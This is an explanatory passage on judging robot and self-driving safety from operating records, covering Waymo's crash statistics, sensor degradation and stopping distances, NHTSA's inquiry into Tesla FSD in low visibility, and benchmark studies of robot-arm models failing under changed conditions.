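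When a robot moves to a new site, its program stays the same but the conditions it must handle change. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment puts on software. An engineer can calculate how a heavier load will affect a steel beam, but has no comparable scale for the move from an aisle to a loading bay. When a colleague remarked that a million miles might be enough to show that a driverless fleet crashes no more often than human drivers, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, added that the miles must cover the same range of conditions, equally often. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that any claim of dependability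 should be precise about what it covers, since no system is dependable under all conditions.

After a change, the old record becomes prior evidence, and its weight depends on how much of what made the robot safe remains. If an update changes only the battery display, and the maker can show that the display has no connection to the braking system, the owner can still count nearly all of the 200,000 hours. If it changes how the software filters dust out of the scanner data, the 4,000 dusty hours are almost useless as evidence. The same arithmetic applies to deciding how long to test each rise in autonomy.

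### The robotaxi record

The best argument against this pessimism is that some fleets have now driven enough miles to judge their injury rates. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is well above the 161 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's example for injuries, and more than Waymo needs, because a large difference can be detected in fewer miles than a 20% difference.

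Waymo's *Safety Impact* page compares the company's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. The published figures imply that Waymo had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. For crashes with any reported injury, they imply about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts, treating the human rate as exact.

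| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

These are the company's own calculations, but they are based on crash reports it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the work. The latest peer-reviewed version, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that it found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. An earlier paper by the same group found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, so the result has held up as the mileage has grown.

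Two other kinds of evidence agree with it. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files the federal reports. The mix is consistent with Waymo's results, but because the comparison doesn't use mileage, it can't show how often any of the vehicles crash.

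Small choices can shift the human benchmark a lot. Most crashes involve about two vehicles. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet counts one vehicle for each crash it has, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make it look almost twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

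### Objections to the comparison, and Waymo's answers

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo answers that it also leaves freeways out of the figures for human drivers, and gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its own vehicles drive most. This makes the comparison fair for those streets but doesn't extend the result to other roads. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to report on them yet.

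None of the five areas gets much snow, so neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much driving in snow. Waymo argues that using human crashes from the same places implicitly accounts for many other driving conditions. That is reasonable for rain and fog if its vehicles drive in bad weather as often as people do. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, because human mileage is available only as a yearly average. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to Waymo if robotaxis drive more at night than most people do.

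The human-driver benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis may well want that average, since it reflects the drivers now on its roads, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober friend needs a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo says nobody can calculate that properly, because there are no mileage data for such drivers.

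Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, so it includes them with serious injuries. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, three or four deaths would be expected over Waymo's distance, so even a fleet with none would only just pass a test at the 5% significance level. Waymo also points to simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These results are encouraging for crashes caused by human mistakes, but reconstructions of human crashes cannot include the kinds that only a robot would cause.

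**Events that the data leave out.** *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The comparison counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo vehicle. Waymo does this to match police records, which also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. But if a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it swerve into each other, the crash doesn't count. A crash also goes into the serious category only once Waymo has obtained the police report. With counts this low, two more serious crashes from late reports would lower the 95% reduction to 91%.

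The most important objection for anyone worried about late failures is that averages can hide bad conditions. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of Waymo's miles were in thick fog and that its vehicles were three times as dangerous there as an average human driver. They would have had about 1.7 serious crashes in fog. That fits within a total of three, so the overall figure could still show a 95% reduction.

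The published breakdowns show differences that the average conceals. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's vehicles had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. They had 95% fewer serious crashes across all five areas together and 100% fewer in Atlanta, but the Atlanta figure is based on only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

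Pooling also hides changes over time, because the 271.3 million miles cover many versions of the software. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group for a useful comparison, and that recent miles dominate the total anyway because the fleet has grown so fast. Both points are true, but neither is evidence of how a newly installed version will perform.

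Injuries sometimes result from mechanical faults rather than software, and millions of miles of good driving are weak evidence that the wheels on an ageing car will stay on. In Austin in May 2025, the front left wheel came off a Waymo vehicle at night and a passenger suffered a minor injury. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the company's most serious crashes and considered this arguably the one that was most clearly Waymo's fault.

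### What the owner can take from this

The robotaxi data show that Waymo's vehicles have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets of these five areas. The human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase that difference, and none of the objections implies an error close to that size. Operating experience can therefore teach us something about robot safety, at least for injuries and for very large fleets.

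Waymo's crash data don't settle the risk of death, the risk in snow or on freeways, or the safety of any other company's vehicles. They also don't measure the risk in the particular situations that have led Waymo to recall its software. Waymo says it decides whether its vehicles are "safe enough" before each release, through a *safety case* (a structured argument with test results and acceptance criteria), and uses the crash data afterwards to check that the process worked. This is close to Littlewood and Strigini's recommendation that most of the confidence must come from evidence other than the record.

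The warehouse owner is much worse off than Waymo. He has no human benchmark for a robot carrying pallets, and he would need 180,000 hours of operation in dust without an injury to lower the upper bound for the loading bay from 45 injuries a year to one. That would take 45 years in the aisles, which have 4,000 dusty hours of operation a year. It would take three years in the bay, but the people working there would be exposed to the risk during that time.

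He could learn more from a week of tests with a dummy. If he closes the bay, stirs up the dust, and moves the dummy into a robot's path 300 times at the new speed, and the robot stops in time every time, the rule of three puts the chance of a miss below 1% per encounter. These trials test the robot in the relevant conditions, but 300 may not be enough. If people step in front of robots in the dust 1,000 times a year, a 1% chance of a miss could still mean ten collisions a year. The trials also cover only the dust he stirred up and the ways he moved the dummy, so before planning them he needs to know how dust affects a laser scanner and which approaches the scanner is most likely to miss.

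## How degraded sensing leads to a collision

A laser scanner measures distance by timing how long pulses of infrared light take to bounce back. Dust scatters and absorbs some of the light, so a distant person may reflect too little for the scanner to register. The grains also reflect light, which can look like an obstacle where there is none. A robot that stopped for every such echo would hardly move in dusty air, so its software usually filters them out. But a filter that removes faint echoes may also remove the echo from a worker in dark overalls.

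Dust leads to a collision only if the robot's software misses the worker or loses track of her, the robot gets no warning that its sensor data is poor, and it keeps driving too fast to stop before reaching her.

### How sensor data get worse

| Cause | Effect on the data | Usual onset |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | Part of the image turns white and loses all detail | Sudden, for example when a car turns towards a low sun |
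| Fog, smoke or dust | Distant objects fade, and particles may cause false echoes | Seconds to minutes |
| Dirt on a lens or scanner window | Blur, or a patch where the sensor detects nothing | Days or weeks, but a splash of mud is sudden |
| Wear | A weaker laser, a scratched lens or a noisier image | Months or years |
| Lost calibration | Objects appear in the wrong place | Sudden after a knock, slow through vibration |
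| Timing drift | Objects appear where they were a moment ago | Hours or days of continuous running |

Fog affects distant objects much more than near ones. The contrast between an object and its background, as a camera records it, falls exponentially with the distance *d*:

$$C = C_0\, e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $C_0$ is the contrast close up and β depends on how thick the fog is. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, a car 25 metres away keeps 38% of its contrast and one 50 metres away keeps 14%. The nearest car can therefore look fine when a stopped lorry farther on has almost disappeared. Fog weakens a laser scanner's signal even faster with distance, because the light crosses the fog twice.

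A calibration error also matters more at a distance. If a sensor's mount twists by one degree, a person four metres away appears 7 centimetres from her true position, which is probably harmless. A car 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres off, which could place it in the wrong lane.

Machines can correct some of these problems themselves. In its questions to Tesla, NHTSA counts only conditions that the car can't clear. It notes that wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure adjustment with some bright light.

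Slow changes are the most likely to end a long clean record, because they are too small to notice on any particular day. Suppose that dirt and wear reduce a scanner's range by 1% each week. After a year, a range of 4 metres has shrunk to 2.4 metres. The robot may still have had no incidents, because it seldom needed the lost range. Someone who watches the robot every day probably wouldn't notice the difference, although a mechanic who compared the scanner with a new one would see it at once.

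### Wrong data that look normal

If someone unplugs the scanner, almost any industrial robot will stop because its controller no longer receives data. A scanner with a dirty window is more dangerous because it keeps sending measurements on time and in the right format. A camera in glare also keeps delivering its full frame rate. Both would pass a check that the sensor is on and sending data.

A missing echo can mean that the space ahead is empty or that something absorbed the light. Well-designed software marks space it couldn't measure as unknown, but this doesn't help if the planner treats unknown space as free.

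Cameras have a similar problem. The software that finds people in an image usually gives each possible person a score between 0 and 1 and passes on only those above a threshold, say 0.5. In clear air a worker might score 0.9. If glare lowers her score to 0.4, the software drops her from the list, and the planner receives the same empty list as it would for an empty aisle. The planner then chooses the robot's speed without the low score, which would have signaled uncertainty. If the glare hides her completely, the software produces no score for her at all.

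Software can also lose an object after detecting it. Most systems keep an object in memory for a short time after it drops out of view, then delete it. If a driver has set cruise control to 65 miles per hour and the car is following a van at 45, a simple cruise controller that loses the van will speed up toward 65.

### A clock that drifted for 100 hours

The best-known case of an error that grew with running time is the failure of a Patriot air-defence battery during the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, the battery, which was supposed to protect the area around Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours.

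The US General Accounting Office, which carried out investigations for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. The computer counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimal. The computer had room for only 24 bits and cut off the rest, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tenth it counted. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, and

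$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}$$

The clock error of a third of a second mattered because a Scud travels more than a kilometre and a half each second. After detecting one, the radar predicted its next position and searched only a small window around that position. At Dhahran the window was off by 687 metres, so the radar found nothing there and the system treated the original detection as false.

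The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. Over a few hours the error was too small to matter, and a restart reset it to zero, so a test of normal length would not have exposed it. Israeli forces noticed the drift after eight hours of running and told the US Army two weeks before the attack. The Army warned its crews about "very long run times" without specifying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the soldiers died. (Whether a correct clock would have saved them is uncertain, because analysts later disputed how many Scuds the Patriots had destroyed at all.)

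Modern robots rarely have this exact fault, but many combine several sensors that each have a clock. Two ordinary quartz clocks can easily drift apart by more than a second a day. Engineers therefore synchronise them continually, but the synchronisation can fail without an alarm. If the clocks are then 0.2 seconds apart, a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second may combine a camera image with a scan taken 30 centimetres away. The error disappears at the next restart, so an investigator can easily miss it.

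### Too little room to stop

A robot stops in time only if it detects a person from farther away than the distance it needs to stop. That distance has two parts: the robot covers the first before the brakes start to work and the second while it slows down. At a speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and braking *a*,

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the warehouse robots take 0.3 seconds to react and brake at 1 m/s², which is gentle enough to keep a pallet from sliding off. At 1.5 metres per second they need

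$$1.5 \times 0.3 + \frac{1.5^2}{2} = 1.58 \text{ metres}$$

At the proposed 2.0 metres per second, they need 2.6 metres to stop. This one-third increase in speed lengthens the stopping distance by 65%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Suppose also that the scanner reliably detects a standing person at 4 metres in clear air and at 2 metres in dust.

| Speed | Distance needed | Clear air, 4 m range | Dust, 2 m range |
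|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.58 m | Stops 2.4 m short of the person | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.60 m | Stops 1.4 m short | Hits the person at about 1.1 m/s |

In dust, the faster robot covers 0.6 metres before its brakes act, and then has 1.4 metres left for braking. Its speed on contact is

$$\sqrt{2.0^2 - 2 \times 1 \times 1.4} \approx 1.1 \text{ m/s}$$

That is a slow walking pace, but with a loaded pallet on board it could easily break someone's ankle.

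The collision happens only when dust and extra speed combine. The robot passes a test at the new speed in clear air, and its year of dusty hours at the old speed also looks safe, so the owner has to test the new speed in dust. After an accident, both would count as causes, because removing either one would have prevented it.

The slower robot's 40-centimetre margin is thin. If dust on the floor makes the wheels slip and lowers the braking from 1 to 0.7 m/s², the robot needs 2.06 metres to stop and bumps into the person. A filter that lets the robot work in dust can have the same effect. Some filters register an object only after it appears in several scans in a row. If that adds 0.3 seconds, the robot needs 2.03 metres to stop, which also uses up the whole margin.

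The table also covers only a person who stands still. If a worker who hasn't noticed the robot walks towards it at 1 metre per second in the dust, the slower robot hits her at about 0.9 metres per second. So although the old speed is safer in the loading bay, some people there are still at risk.

The same calculation should include the range that a scanner slowly loses to dirt and wear. If the scanner loses 1% of its range a week, after a year it reaches 2.4 metres, which is still enough for a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second to stop. If the owner then raises the speed to 2.0 metres per second, the robot can no longer stop within that range, even in clear air. The new speed would seem to have caused the resulting accident, but a clean window and a new laser would also have prevented it.

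A robot could avoid all this by slowing down when its range falls. The highest speed from which it can stop within a range *r* is

$$v_{\max} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ar}$$

For the warehouse robots this gives 2.5 metres per second with a range of 4 metres, 1.7 with 2 metres and 1.1 with 1 metre. The calculation needs a trustworthy value for *r*, which a scanner with a dirty window doesn't supply, so the robot has to estimate it through degradation detection.

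### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The fullest public account of this sequence concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes a car while a human driver supervises. FSD originally used cameras and radar. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. At that time it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla also remotely switched off the radar in older cars that had one.

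On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged hit and killed a pedestrian. The car was a 2021 Model Y, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla submitted the crash report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and the next day began developing an update to how the system detects degraded sensing. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the crash prompted the update.

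NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, based on the fatal crash and three others. By the time it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The same day, it opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. That is about 800,000 more than the preliminary evaluation covered, largely because the analysis includes newer model years. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

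In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the degradation detection system in Tesla's FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the driver got no warning or got it too late to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated versions of degradation detection.

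The faster a car is travelling, the earlier the driver needs a warning. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 miles per hour, or 29 metres per second, towards a stopped vehicle. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs about 104 metres to stop. To prevent a collision, the alert must come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle at its initial speed. If the alert comes only one second before, the car hits at full speed because the driver hasn't started braking. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the actual speed in each crash and the time between the last visibility alert and the crash.

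Tesla told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Jalopnik calls this a failing grade. The estimate does look poor for a function meant to catch such conditions, and it comes from Tesla itself. "May have affected" is also a weaker claim than "would have prevented". But nine crashes are a small sample, and all of them are failures of the system without the update, so they can't show how often the update has since warned drivers in time. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

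The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. The crash rate is even harder to establish. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but total FSD mileage doesn't show how many miles were driven in fog or glare.

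NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 requests, several of which closely follow the sequence from signal to collision. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring its view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. With those figures, anyone could do the stopping calculation for a Tesla.

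NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether anyone tested the effect on drivers. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms, but if a quieter alert made drivers take 3 seconds to react instead of 1.5, the car in the example above would need another 44 metres to stop. NHTSA also asks about changes that Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards.

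NHTSA asked Tesla whether each of 15 public statements is accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". If drivers believed him, they would have had less reason to take over when visibility got worse.

NHTSA's request about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" attracted the most press coverage. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras, and has asked for the emails, tests and reports behind it. Playtech.ro's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the contents aren't public and that the title could be ironic or refer to one narrow technical scenario. The title doesn't show that Tesla concluded internally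 that removing radar was a mistake.

EA26002 is an engineering analysis, the last step before the agency either closes a case or presses for a recall (Electrek, 2026), and is not a finding of defect. Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's requests, but the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an article about a crash on 13 October, still describes EA26002 as a continuing inquiry and mentions no decision. The cases may be late failures as defined here, but the public documents don't give the history of the individual cars, and the cause of each crash remains undecided.

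### Tesla's defence

Tesla says FSD assists a driver who must stay attentive and step in when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters. On this view, a driver who can see fog through the windscreen shouldn't need an alert to slow down. The argument is stronger for fog than for glare, because glare may affect a camera and the driver's eyes differently. It is weakest when the display doesn't show that the software has lost track of the car in front. NHTSA says the drivers may not have realised they were responsible for intervening.

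On an earnings call in April 2025, the company also described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, in NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests software that works from raw measurements of light instead of a processed picture. That could help, because ordinary processing throws away detail in very bright areas. It couldn't recover detail where the light had already overwhelmed the sensor, and it would help less in fog, which scatters much of the light from a distant car before it reaches the camera.

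Outsiders can't check how well the technique works. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of the company's presentation on it secret. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says that a further reply that summer has no public version. Secret tests can't reassure the public, even though companies often have legitimate reasons to protect technical information.

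Tesla's broadest defence of FSD is its collision statistics. Cars with FSD engaged travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision, compared with Tesla's estimate of 699,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). But people driving Teslas manually with the active safety features on had one about every 2.1 million miles, so FSD's advantage over them is about 2.4 to 2.7 times, rather than more than sevenfold. Senator Markey's office, citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading in a letter to NHTSA (2026).

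Even if the smaller ratio is right, it is an average and, like Waymo's, could hide poor results in fog. Drivers may also switch FSD off when the weather turns bad, in which case the harder miles would be counted as manual driving.

Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that Tesla began releasing another update, version 15, on 21 November 2026 and claimed "25x better handling of safety critical cases". That figure covers critical cases in general, so it doesn't show whether the car handles glare, fog and dust better. The release notes also mention better speed handling in bad weather, which would be a real improvement if the car slows down enough. According to the same notes, version 15 monitors drivers less strictly in the faster driving profiles, which seems a strange choice while NHTSA is asking whether drivers are ready to intervene.

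### Cameras alone, or radar and lidar as well

Jalopnik quotes Musk giving two reasons for dropping radar. He said vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than useful signal, and that cameras and neural networks should be enough because people drive with eyes and brains.

People show that driving by sight is possible, but they also crash in fog. Those who drive safely in it do so largely by slowing down. A car with only cameras could also slow down, as long as it can tell how far it can see. Detecting degradation is therefore far more important in a car without radar, because little else would reveal that the cameras had missed something.

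Critics argue that Tesla gave up a sensor that works where cameras don't. Electrek reports that Tesla's own engineers had warned that cameras alone would be vulnerable to environmental interference. Radar generally works well in low visibility because its radio waves are much longer than the droplets and grains in the air. Lidar, the type of laser sensor that the warehouse robots use, loses range in fog and dust for the reasons given above, so Jalopnik overstates its reliability when it says that these conditions have little effect on radar or lidar. Lidar's main advantages over a camera are that it measures distance directly and doesn't need daylight.

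Radar also produces errors. Metal surfaces cause stray reflections, and a typical car radar measures height poorly, so a bridge or an overhead sign can register as a stopped car. When radar reports an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the software has to choose which sensor to rely on.

Suppose, using invented figures, that in glare a car's camera misses 20% of stopped cars and its radar misses 5%, and that their misses are independent. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only the 1% that both miss. But it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms, and needless braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash. If the car brakes only when both report one, false alarms become rare. But it then misses 24% of stopped cars, more than with either sensor alone, so adding radar this way can make the car less safe.

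Better software weights each sensor according to the conditions, for example by relying more on radar in fog and more on the camera under a steel bridge. To do this, it has to recognise the fog, so a car with radar still needs degradation detection. Radar makes degradation easier to detect. If the radar is tracking a van that the camera has lost, the disagreement is evidence that something is wrong, and the car can start to slow down before the software works out which sensor is at fault.

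Musk and his critics could both be right about radar noise. Most driving is in reasonable visibility, where good cameras outperform radar at most tasks and radar's false alarms are a nuisance. Removing radar could therefore improve average performance and still make the car more dangerous in the small share of miles with fog or glare, which matters most for failures that come after long reliable service.

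I think the critics have the better argument about low visibility, at least for detecting vehicles ahead, because cars are large and metal and reflect radar well. The case is less clear for the pedestrian killed in 2023, because a person reflects radar much more weakly. No public evidence shows how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented. Comparing Teslas with Waymo's robotaxis, which use cameras, radar and lidar, doesn't settle the question either, because the cars also differ in their maps, their software and where they drive.

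Radar on each robot would get through the dust better than a scanner does. But it would also pick up reflections from the steel racks and lorries in the loading bay, so the warehouse owner would have to run the same trials on it with a dummy, at the new speed and in real dust.

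## How robots fail in conditions they were not trained or tested for

A robot can hit someone even when all its sensors work well. In the loading bay, for example, the scanner might measure a kneeling worker accurately, but the software might still treat her as a pallet.

### A missing rule and an accidental regularity

An engineer who writes a robot's software by hand can cause this kind of failure by leaving out a case. Suppose a robot must stop for anything taller than 50 centimetres and may drive up to anything lower. This rule omits people who kneel or lie down. The robot makes the same mistake every time, a careful reader of the code can spot the gap, and the engineer can add a line to fix it.

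A learned model has no such line to read. Developers usually train it by imitation, as Agia describes: people demonstrate a task many times, and training adjusts the model until its movements match theirs. The model can come to rely on any feature of the images that predicts the right movement, including an accidental one. Suppose the camera stood on the same tripod, in the same place, during every demonstration, so that a cup in the middle of the picture was always 40 centimetres from the arm. A model that reaches 40 centimetres whenever the cup is in the middle of the picture would match every demonstration. If a cleaner then nudges the tripod, the cup appears in a different part of the picture, and the gripper closes beside it.

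The position of an object can mislead a model in the same way. If a bottle stood in the same spot in every demonstration, a model could match them by always reaching for that spot, whether or not the bottle was there.

### Small errors that grow

People who demonstrate a task seldom make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. If the arm drifts a centimetre off the usual path, the next camera image differs slightly from any in the recordings. This makes the next movement less reliable, and it may take the arm farther off the path, where the images differ even more.

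Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and at each step the arm has a 1% chance of leaving the familiar path. If it always recovered at once, it would make one wrong movement per task on average. If it never recovered, it would stay on the path to the end in only 37% of attempts, and the average number of wrong movements would be

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^{t}\right) \approx 37$$

Doubling the task to 200 steps about triples that number, to 114. Real robots fall between the two extremes, because training on varied data teaches some recovery. But a robot that works well on short tasks can do much worse on long ones, even if each step is no harder.

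An error in interpreting the task can also have no visible effect until the robot touches something much later, according to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot-arm safety. A test that checks each step separately could miss the error.

### LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO

Researchers test how much a model depends on accidental regularities by changing one feature of a task and counting how often the robot still succeeds. Many start from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's standard test reuses the training tasks and moves the objects by amounts too small to see. A model can therefore score well by repeating memorised movements.

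*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent, with averages calculated from the paper's results. Several of the ten are variants of one model, so the averages are only a rough guide.

| What changed | Average of ten models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6 | 76.5 | 97.6 |
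| Camera position or angle | 28.5 | 0.3 | 66.4 |
| Starting position of the arm | 30.5 | 4.1 | 50.3 |
| Noise or blur in the image | 50.8 | 12.2 | 79.4 |
| Objects added or moved | 60.9 | 31.6 | 77.1 |
| Lighting | 61.0 | 4.4 | 91.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3 | 26.8 | 83.6 |
| Background | 67.5 | 14.5 | 92.5 |

Fei and colleagues call such changes in camera viewpoint modest, which is fair for turns of 2 to 10 degrees. But they also move the camera to as much as twice its original distance, and a person might struggle to steer a robot arm from that view without practice.

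New wording had little effect on one of the better models because the model was barely using its instructions. Its success on one group of tasks hardly changed when the researchers gave it a blank instruction. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object.

LIBERO-PRO found the same weakness with cruder tests. When the arm was told to put salad dressing in a basket, it reached for a can of soup that had replaced the dressing. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the empty spot, and when they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made nearly the same movements as before. They ran three models 50 times per task, changing the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% dropped to 0% under some of these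 changes. π0.5, the newest of the three, scored 38% on one group of tasks after the objects were moved, while the other two scored 0%.

The drop to zero is compatible with the 61% in the table for added or moved objects, because the 61% combines two changes. Fei and colleagues found that for several models, extra objects made little difference, while moving the target object made a large one.

Training on more varied examples helps with some changes much more than others. Fei and colleagues retrained one model on more than 20,000 successful runs under altered conditions and tested it on their full set of 10,030 tasks. Overall success rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting position only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The retraining runs and the test came from the same automated process, so the improvement shows that a model can learn variations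 its developers thought of, but gives little evidence of how it would handle others.

### Newer models

The 2026 models score much higher overall on the 10,030 tasks than the original ten models, the best of which scored 69.6%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80% for a model with no extra training on the altered tasks, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for another.

Newer models handle some changes that older ones handled badly, but they still do poorly on others. ΔWAM succeeded 96.2% of the time with a changed starting position, where the best of the ten older models had succeeded only about half the time. With a moved camera it succeeded only 60.9% of the time, about 15 points behind the best competing model. The approach in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), which expresses movements relative to what the robot currently sees, scored 69.7% with a moved camera and 98.3% under changed light.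 The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scored roughly as well as good older models overall, but only 9.8% with a moved camera. A buyer can't assume that a newer model will handle a particular change just because its overall score is higher.

Many robot arms also carry a camera on the wrist, which moves with the gripper and gives a close view of the object. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, only the other camera was moved, and models with a wrist camera generally coped better. But these models may depend heavily on the wrist camera. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), another simulated test, covering the wrist camera cut π0.5's success to 2%, while covering the room camera cut it to 20%. *RoboLab* (2026) found that models usually succeeded only if the wrist camera stayed close to its normal position, although they tolerated large changes in lighting.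 Refitting the camera slightly crooked after replacing a gripper may therefore change the robot's behaviour more than a large change in the room's lighting.

### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of tasks normally and 30% when its camera has shifted, and the camera has shifted in 10% of tasks. Its average is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 88.5\%$$

Judged by that average, the robot seems only slightly worse, but it fails 14 times as often in the affected tasks. If the shift affected only 1% of tasks, the average success rate would be 94.4%, and the difference would probably go unnoticed.

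An average success rate can also hide the effect of a change in conditions, because gains cancel losses. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) ran the same 80 simulated household episodes with and without each change. Under the mildest change in lighting, seven successes became failures and six failures became successes, so the total fell only from 59 to 58. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since a model can succeed once and fail the next time in identical conditions. When the camera was turned by a medium amount, 21 of the 59 successes became failures.

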